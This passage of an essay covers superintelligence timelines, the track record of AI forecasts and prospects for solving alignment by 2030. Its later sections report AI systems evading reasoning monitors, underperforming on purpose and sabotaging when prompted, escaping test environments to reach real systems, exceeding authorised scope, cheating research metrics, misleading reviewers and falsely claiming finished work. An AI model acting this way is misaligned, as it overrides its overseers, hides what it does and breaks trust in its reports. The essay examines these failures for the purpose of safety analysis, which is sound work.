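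In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that METR's headline time horizon sets a low bar, because it requires a model to succeed only half the time. He pointed out that a software engineer may oversee a project for months, and said unreliability has always been AI's main weakness. Marcus also thinks many recent gains came from adding symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, rather than from making the models larger. These tools are most useful where a computer can check the answer, so he sees no evidence that Claude Mythos Preview was an important step towards broad superintelligence.

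OpenAI's data support what Marcus says about reliability. But whether the gains come from scaling or from symbolic tools matters less for when superintelligence arrives. If language models improve faster with symbolic tools, companies will use them. Marcus would then be right about the limits of scaling, and superintelligence could still arrive early.

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who left Meta to start his own company, has a more basic objection. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text doesn't build the kind of internal model of the world that people use to plan, and that making the system larger won't fix this. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could reply that AI research happens on computers, so an AI might do it well despite understanding the physical world poorly, and might even discover the missing method. That reply fails if choosing good experiments requires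 the same missing ability. OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, although one told the company he had no confidence this would last.

After the results of 2026, sceptics can no longer credibly claim that language models only repeat or recombine what people already know. Pachocki reports that an OpenAI model answered a series of long-standing mathematical questions, and Mother Jones calls the leading models superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. The claim that pretraining had stopped yielding gains also looks wrong, unless Ord is right about OpenAI's graph. Sceptical claims about reliability and judgement have held up better. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, though some pretraining researchers had developed theirs in conversation with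 Codex, the company's coding agent.

Some sceptics make a narrower claim. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI to change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he says that this view holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He also argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, which is a claim about jobs rather than the date of superintelligence.

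### What the two sides should expect to see by early 2028

The two views imply different results over the next 12 to 18 months. The figures for the 80% horizon are extrapolated from either a four-month doubling time or the slow growth that OpenAI's data imply for March to October. The other entries are rough interpretations of each position, not published predictions.

| What to watch | Late 2026 | If early dates are right | If later dates are right |
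|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks | About 16 minutes | About four hours | About half an hour |
| Pace on the capabilities index | 16.4 points a year at OpenAI, about 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic | Keeps rising at both companies | Levels off, or falls as computing power grows more slowly |
| Source of the main ideas behind new models | Mostly people | Mostly AI | Mostly people, with more help from AI |
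| Staff a team would give up to keep its agents | 40% | Nearly all of its software engineers | Perhaps half |

Pachocki thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession "as soon as 2027", much as it did with results in mathematics. If AI has found few such advances by early 2028, that would support the view that it does best where answers are easy to check.

A deliberate slowdown would make these results harder to interpret, because if companies pause for safety reasons, the index may rise slowly even though the feedback loop is strong. The most useful measurement would then be how much more research people get done with each better model, since this doesn't depend on how often companies release one. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish direct measures of this, along with how fast training efficiency is growing and how they divide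 research spending between people and computing power.

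## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Events may not settle the dispute between early and late dates before 2028, but people have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. Their forecasts include large errors in both directions. Several pioneers of AI predicted that machines would match human abilities decades too soon. More recent forecasters have more often underestimated how well AI would do on particular tests a year or more ahead. These errors don't cancel out, because the two groups were answering different kinds of question.

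### Human-level machines by 1980

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, wanted to know how far to discount modern predictions about AI, so Muehlhauser (2016) traced the best-known early ones to their sources. He found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973.

| Who | When | What they expected | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer as world chess champion | 1967 |
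| I. J. Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", then an intelligence explosion | 1972 to 1989 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | An explosive development in science, driven by machines | 1978 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Probably an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
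| I. J. Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |
| Marvin Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 |

The chess prediction is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Deep Blue could only play chess, although some early researchers had believed that a machine able to play great chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour.

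Simon's line about "any work" is usually quoted from a 1965 book, which would move the deadline to 1985. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Taken literally, the prediction was wrong whichever date is used.

In 1962 Good guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, so his date slipped by two years for every year that passed.

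Minsky may never have made the most extreme prediction in the table. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Other researchers told Darrach that this might be wishful and that they would need 15 years. Minsky denied the quotation and later called it made up. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article: it calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot as ready to explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's 1967 statement is better evidence because he wrote it himself, and it was also too optimistic.

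The pioneers were more hopeful than their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. More than half therefore expected them by 2022, which was too early on any strict reading of "adult human level", but the 42% who made up the largest group have not yet been proved wrong.

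### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which gives a broader picture of how well people predict than a few famous quotations can. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, they report that 95 of the predictions gave a date for something like human-level AI. They reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

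The predicted dates that Armstrong and Sotala studied varied widely, often by fifty years or more. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34% of the predictions classed as expert and 39% of the rest. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work sound relevant now, and nobody can prove them wrong for most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

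Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts predicted no differently from non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a spreadsheet mistake, and they agreed. Armstrong and Sotala had compared predictions that relied on "expert authority" with those that relied on anything else, such as a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and several people, including I. J. Good, appeared in both groups.

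When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, 54% of researchers working specifically on AGI expected AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47% of futurists and 27% of other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but they fit the idea that people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. They do not show which group is more accurate, since most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

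The sample's 95 predictions also come from overlapping groups of people, so they contain much less information than 95 independent predictions would. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a similar collection came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) tried to estimate the likely bias, guessing that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than survey answers, and that groups selected for optimism give medians about two decades earlier than others. These guesses concern predictions that mostly looked decades ahead, so adding twenty years to a forecast for 2028 because its author works at an AI company would be a crude correction.

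The habit of predicting human-level AI in about twenty years outlasted the field's pioneers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, who gave a 50% chance that by 2040, 27 or 28 years away, a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They gave a 10% chance that this would happen by 2022. It didn't, but that doesn't make the forecast a mistake, because a well-judged 10% forecast should come true only one time in ten.

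The objection that AI is always twenty years away has little force against a forecast of superintelligence in 2028, which is only two years ahead. Such a forecast can still be badly wrong, but it can be checked soon.

### Claims by company leaders

Company leaders often make predictions that come due soon enough to check, but the wording can make them hard to score, as four well-known examples show.

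| Who and when | What he said | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, on X, March 2024 | AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" next year | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, in Tokyo, February 2025 | An OpenAI model might become the world's best competitive programmer | End of 2025 | Roughly met |
| Dario Amodei, at the Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | AI would be writing "90% of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |
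| Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | None | Impossible to miss |

By the end of 2025, AI could beat nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but Musk's forecast was about human intelligence in general. GPT-5 had scored only 57% on Hendrycks's measure of AGI. In the same post, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. By July 2026, he expected AI to exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in about 2031.

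Altman's prediction was much more accurate. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems set at the world finals of the main university programming contest, and the best human team solved 11. This doesn't quite match his prediction, which was about a ranking of individual programmers rather than a team contest. Like Deep Blue's victory, the system's result was a narrow success at a task whose answers a computer can check.

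Amodei did not limit his claim about code to Anthropic when he made it in March. He later argued that it had come true inside the company and at some firms it worked with. Even if it had, that is a much smaller claim than the one most listeners heard.

Some claims have no deadline. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* quotes Altman's prediction that billion-dollar companies with ten people would appear "pretty soon". When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that two or three people with AI could run one in about two and a half years, Altman agreed and thought AI could do it sooner. This later prediction can eventually be scored, although "can do it" might mean that such a company exists or only that AI is good enough to run one.

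Four claims are too few to estimate a success rate, especially when they are famous partly because they were bold. But they are a reason to check whether a leader's forecast is about a test, one company or the whole world. Altman's forecast about a test was right, while Musk and Amodei were wrong on much broader claims.

### Forecasts that expected too little

The best evidence that forecasts have been too cautious comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%.

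Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and they were much closer. The result on MATH was 69.6%, slightly lower than he expected (the 41st percentile of his distribution). The result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, was 86.4%, somewhat higher than he expected (the 66th percentile). Other forecasters again underestimated progress. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt wrote that he had become more optimistic that experts could forecast accurately if they had some training and the right incentives.

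The largest test of this kind began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They made forecasts on topics including AI and nuclear war, and worked in teams that tried to persuade one another. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had assigned to AI results that later occurred.

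| What happened | Domain experts' chance | Superforecasters' chance |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the three benchmarks, language models scored well above what either group expected. The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasting, gave the four outcomes an average chance of 9.7%. Domain experts did better here, with an average of 24.6%.

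Across all 38 resolved questions in the tournament, however, experts on their own subjects and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

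Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat the rule. This supports extending trends over a few years, as forecasters who predict early dates do with time horizons, more than it supports predicting that a trend will suddenly steepen.

Recent benchmark forecasts have been more accurate than earlier ones. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts from a survey with the best scores at the end of 2025.

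| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The survey's participants expected large gains in a year and were mostly right. They were less accurate about the combined revenue of the companies trying to build AGI, which they underestimated by a factor of about two.

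The institute's LEAP panel was still too cautious at the end of 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, so they missed by three problems. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI could already solve.

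METR's 80% time horizon also came close to the panel's end-of-2026 forecasts within weeks. In May, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours. With almost eight months to go, it was less than half an hour below the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5.

### AI 2027 against what happened

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a useful contrast because it forecast unusually fast progress and included many checkable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of real progress with the scenario's. For example, a score that rises by 10 points when the scenario has it rising by 20 is moving at 50% of the predicted pace.

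In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. By July they had more data, and their preliminary estimate was about 75%. They graded their own work, but published the individual predictions and results so that others could check them.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI earning $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October |
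| AI speeding up AI research as fast as in the scenario | Slower |
| Computing power growing as fast as in the scenario | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

Most of the written descriptions were also accurate. In the scenario, AI agents that book things for people struggle to find many users, while coding agents start to change how programmers work. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was broadly what happened.

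The overall grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace on the published graph, because the graph contained an error. Readers who relied on the graph therefore expected faster progress than the model predicted.

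Progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* would be too slow to meet the scenario's dates but still very fast. *AI 2027* puts full automation of coding at the start of 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year, about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those become 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they become 28 and 44 months, or August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in staff and computing power, so their own 65% calculation gave mid-2028 and mid-2030. All these figures assume that the later stages, which nobody has yet observed, will slip by the same proportion as the early ones.

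Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved their forecasts later and then earlier again. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028. In February 2026 he expected full automation of coding in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years later. By August Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, assuming development went as fast as technically feasible. In November both expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

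Good forecasts should change unpredictably, so a change of direction is not a fault in itself. A forecaster who knew that her date would be later next year should move it now. The size of the changes matters more. Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moved by more than a year in six months, and Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher then moved by about three years between August and November. Anyone planning around their latest dates should expect them to move again, possibly by years.

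### From test scores to superintelligence

Someone forecasting next year's score on a benchmark can look at the scores from previous years. Nobody has built superintelligence, so forecasters have no comparable record for it, and no base rate for how often AI that automates research goes on to produce it. A forecaster can be very good at extending a trend without knowing whether AI research will soon speed up progress.

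Armstrong and Sotala drew a related distinction between grind, which is progress that comes from enough money and work and can be predicted fairly well, and insight, which needs a new idea that could arrive at any time. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They thought a proof was probably not close because the problem had been open for so long. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher claimed to have proved it with Claude's help. If the proof holds up, it would show how suddenly AI can change such an estimate, but not that all the insights needed for superintelligence will come as quickly.

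Forecasters learn best when they soon find out whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has too few resolved questions to check whether people's probabilities are accurate. In the XPT, only 38 of 172 questions had known answers, and most of those had nothing to do with AI. People who did well on those 38 questions shared no consistent view about long-term risks. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected early dates forecast no more accurately than others.

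Even a clear difference in accuracy would settle less than it might seem to. Suppose someone thinks that the early-date and late-date views are equally likely to be right. If early-date forecasters gave twice as high a probability to what then happened, the odds in favour of their view become:

**1:1 × 2:1 = 2:1**

That is a 67% chance that the early-date view is right. Someone who started at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would end up at 33% (1 to 2). Moving from even odds to 95% would take five independent results of this strength.

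Independent results are hard to find. The XPT's four AI outcomes, for example, all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to miss all four. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the domain experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. Treating them as a single surprise, and using the average probabilities of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

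The same tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, although only five domain experts answered. Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%, and weighting the domain experts 2.5 times as heavily gives just under 7%. Both groups forecast before ChatGPT came out, and both may have been far too low, an error that reweighting can't correct.

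## Could alignment be solved by 2030?

Forecast dates for superintelligence could still shift by years, so nobody knows how long alignment researchers have. How long they need is also unknown, partly because people use the word "solved" for very different achievements.

### What "solved" could mean

In the most modest sense, solving alignment means that today's models tell the truth, refuse to help with serious crimes and stay within the limits that users set. Developers can test much of this directly, because people can still check most of what the models do. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, most current language models are already "pretty well aligned".

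A harder goal is to make the first superhuman AI researchers trustworthy enough to do alignment research. They wouldn't need perfect values, but they would have to look honestly for faults in their successors and report any they found. People would have to accept much of their judgement without checking it.

The hardest task is making superintelligence itself safe, even when everyone together couldn't stop it. Developers normally find a fault, fix it and try again, but they can't retrain a system that has already taken control.

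These goals also have different deadlines. Developers can improve a current model within months, though they have to repeat the testing for each new one. AI systems that do research need to be trustworthy by the time they exist, and the AI Futures Project expects them in 2027. Developers have until the end of takeoff to make superintelligence safe, but that requires far more.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) also requires a solution to come with evidence and arguments that convince other researchers it works. Without them, a company might have a good method but not know it, and would have to either delay unnecessarily or take a risk. The time needed to solve alignment therefore includes the time needed to check that the solution works.

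### How well the models of 2026 behave

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rated the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

But Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and other AI models check it for signs of bad intent. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in this reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The Stack's *Chief Scientist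 warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* reports that the model card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

This makes the good news harder to interpret. If Sol and Astra each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. That is probably not what happened, since Astra also did better on OpenAI's other tests and most of the evasion came when testers asked for it. Still, a developer can't rely on a falling number of flags without knowing how much misbehaviour its monitors miss.

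The trend could continue. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

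Tests before release sometimes catch problems. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from outside test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. In its assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but calls the field "unsettled science". Developers have therefore not fully achieved even the most modest kind of alignment.

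### Time available and time needed

Whether alignment is ready when superintelligence arrives depends on how much time is available and how much is needed, both of which are uncertain. The probability that alignment is ready in time is the chance that superintelligence arrives on each possible date multiplied by the chance that alignment is ready by that date, summed over all dates.

| Superintelligence arrives in | Chance of this | Chance that alignment is ready by then | Contribution |
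|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 4 years | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 10 years | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **38.5%** |

More than three quarters of the total chance of success in this example comes from the case in which ten years are left. If new evidence reversed the probabilities, so that the three arrival times had chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the total would fall to 22%, even though nobody had learned anything about how hard alignment is.

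Four years from December 2026 is the end of 2030, so the example gives alignment a 25% chance of being ready by then. The chance is lower if superintelligence arrives by 2030, because it might arrive after only a year and a half. In the original version, the first two dates have a combined chance of 50% and contribute 8.5 points, so if superintelligence arrives on one of those dates, the chance that alignment is ready in time is 17% (8.5 divided by 50).

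The numbers for alignment are the weakest. Forecasters can use time horizons and index scores to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, but they have no similar measure of how much alignment work remains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, would put the chances for the earlier dates near zero. Its researchers believe that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would lead to "an unprecedented catastrophe" (*The Problem*, 2024). With zeros in the first two rows, the total is 30% for the later dates and 12% for the earlier ones, even if the 60% for ten years is right.

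The calculation also assumes that the two quantities are independent, so that alignment has the same chance of being ready in four years whether superintelligence is then about to arrive or still six years away. That is unlikely if AI does much of the alignment research.

### Research that has to be done in sequence

More money and researchers would help, but perhaps not with all alignment research. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues that some of it has to happen in sequence, so adding people can't speed it up.

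In his illustration, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If superintelligence is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if that gets the other 900 years of work done, because the 25-year pieces cannot be finished in time.

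Soares thinks that many people can share most of the work of studying how current models behave, but not the work of finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He compares finding those concepts to developing general relativity, which he thinks needed one person to spend years rethinking the basic ideas. He also thinks a field often has to build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them, can see what is wrong. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, no matter how important everyone thinks the problem has become.

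The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has shown that any piece of alignment takes 25 years. Critics note that engineers have sped up technology enormously in wartime, whereas Soares takes his examples from theoretical subjects. His supporters reply that alignment researchers don't yet know what they are trying to build, as wartime engineers did.

The argument is strongest if safe superintelligence requires a deep theory of how minds work. It is weaker if researchers can make the next system trustworthy with methods they only partly understand, since that system could then help develop the theory.

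AI might also shorten the sequence. Soares's 25 years are years of human thought, and an AI that thinks 50 times as fast could get through them in six months. But if five of those years consist of waiting for experiments and for people to absorb the results, which faster thinking wouldn't shorten, the work would still take more than five years.

### Early capability brings early help

If superintelligence arrives in 18 months, AI able to do serious research must arrive even sooner. Alignment researchers would then have much more help during those 18 months than in the first 18 months of a ten-year wait, so 5% could be too low. But companies would have less time to test each model, and each might differ more from the one before, so 5% could also be too high. Two more sets of invented numbers illustrate these possibilities.

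| Assumption | Chance that alignment is ready in 1.5, 4 and 10 years | Total with later dates | Total with earlier dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two times are independent | 5%, 25%, 60% | 38.5% | 22% |
| Early AI helps alignment a lot | 15%, 35%, 60% | 43.5% | 30% |
| Haste does more harm than the help does good | 2%, 15%, 60% | 35% | 17.5% |

Earlier dates lower the total in every row. AI would fully offset this loss only if it made alignment as likely to be ready in a year and a half as in ten years.

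How much AI researchers help with alignment depends mostly on how long takeoff lasts and what companies have them work on. If alignment research goes ten times as fast, it makes ten years' worth of progress in a one-year takeoff and two and a half years' worth in a three-month one. But companies could also use the same AI researchers to make AI more capable, which would bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time for alignment.

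OpenAI built its best-known alignment programme on the hope that AI could help with alignment research. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use a great deal of computing power to have it work on aligning stronger systems. To check that this first researcher was safe, the team would search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

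OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team ten months later, in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never got close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years.

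The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But OpenAI never made the attempt on the scale it had announced, so the team's failure is little evidence about whether four years is enough. It is stronger evidence about whether a company will give alignment a large share of its computing power when it also needs that power for products. A plan that relies on AI doing alignment research during takeoff requires companies to commit that computing power when competition may be fiercest.

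### What automated researchers have done

By 2026, AI could do some of the work that the Superalignment team had wanted to automate. Leike had moved to Anthropic, where he and others built agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers on this problem. They also write that they have far more promising ideas than people to test them, and that this shortage of researchers is holding alignment back.

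A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten faults to fix, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them out on a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. After an attempt, the agents saw how far they had moved the model towards a perfect score on three to five tests, shared their results and tried again, for up to two days.

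Chen and colleagues took several precautions against false success. The agents could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A method also counted as a failure if it made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the model's score on another test they had not known about. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

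For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

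Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so luck pushed it up. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The results are stronger evidence that AI can cheaply search through many possible fixes than that its ideas are better than a good researcher's.

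Another experiment more closely resembled a takeoff, in which AI would have to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score on an automated audit and a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working directly towards a high score on that audit, which covered only ten faults. Nobody has shown that so little training could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

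The August study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version added "well-characterized", which reflects the main limit of the result. The agents made progress because a computer could score every attempt. If nobody has noticed a fault, there is no test for it, so the agents have no score to improve. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where results are easier to measure. They did not test whether their fixes would last through long training on other tasks.

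A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In most of these, they resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. Anthropic would lose this reason for optimism if future models' reasoning became as hard to monitor as OpenAI fears.

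### Alignment work that nobody can check

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, argue that automated research could go badly wrong even if the AI isn't deliberately sabotaging it (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*). They worry that a company could end up with a convincing but false assessment that its next model is safe.

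Developers can't release a possibly dangerous AI just to see what it does, so they test something easier, such as its honesty in an experiment. Someone then has to judge what the result implies about a more capable model with real power. Experts disagree about this, and they can all be wrong. An AI that learns from their approval will learn to produce work they find convincing, and any remaining errors will tend to be ones they don't notice. Models already do something like this on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and another in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time to have finished.

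Evidence from many studies is also hard to combine, because the studies may share the same errors. Suppose each of ten studies would miss a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, 30% of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that hides scheming, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. AI researchers that are copies of one model are likely to share more of their assumptions than human researchers do. They will also produce more studies, which makes the evidence look stronger.

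Human scientists make such mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and relativity persuaded them otherwise. Physics could recover because the mistake did no lasting harm. With superintelligence, people might discover a mistake only after they had lost the ability to correct it.

The usual answer is for people to check the first AI researcher, which then helps them check a slightly better one, and so on, so that no step is too large. Even then, small risks add up. If each of ten handovers has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%. The real steps would not be independent. A later system might catch an earlier mistake, but a misaligned one might hide it.

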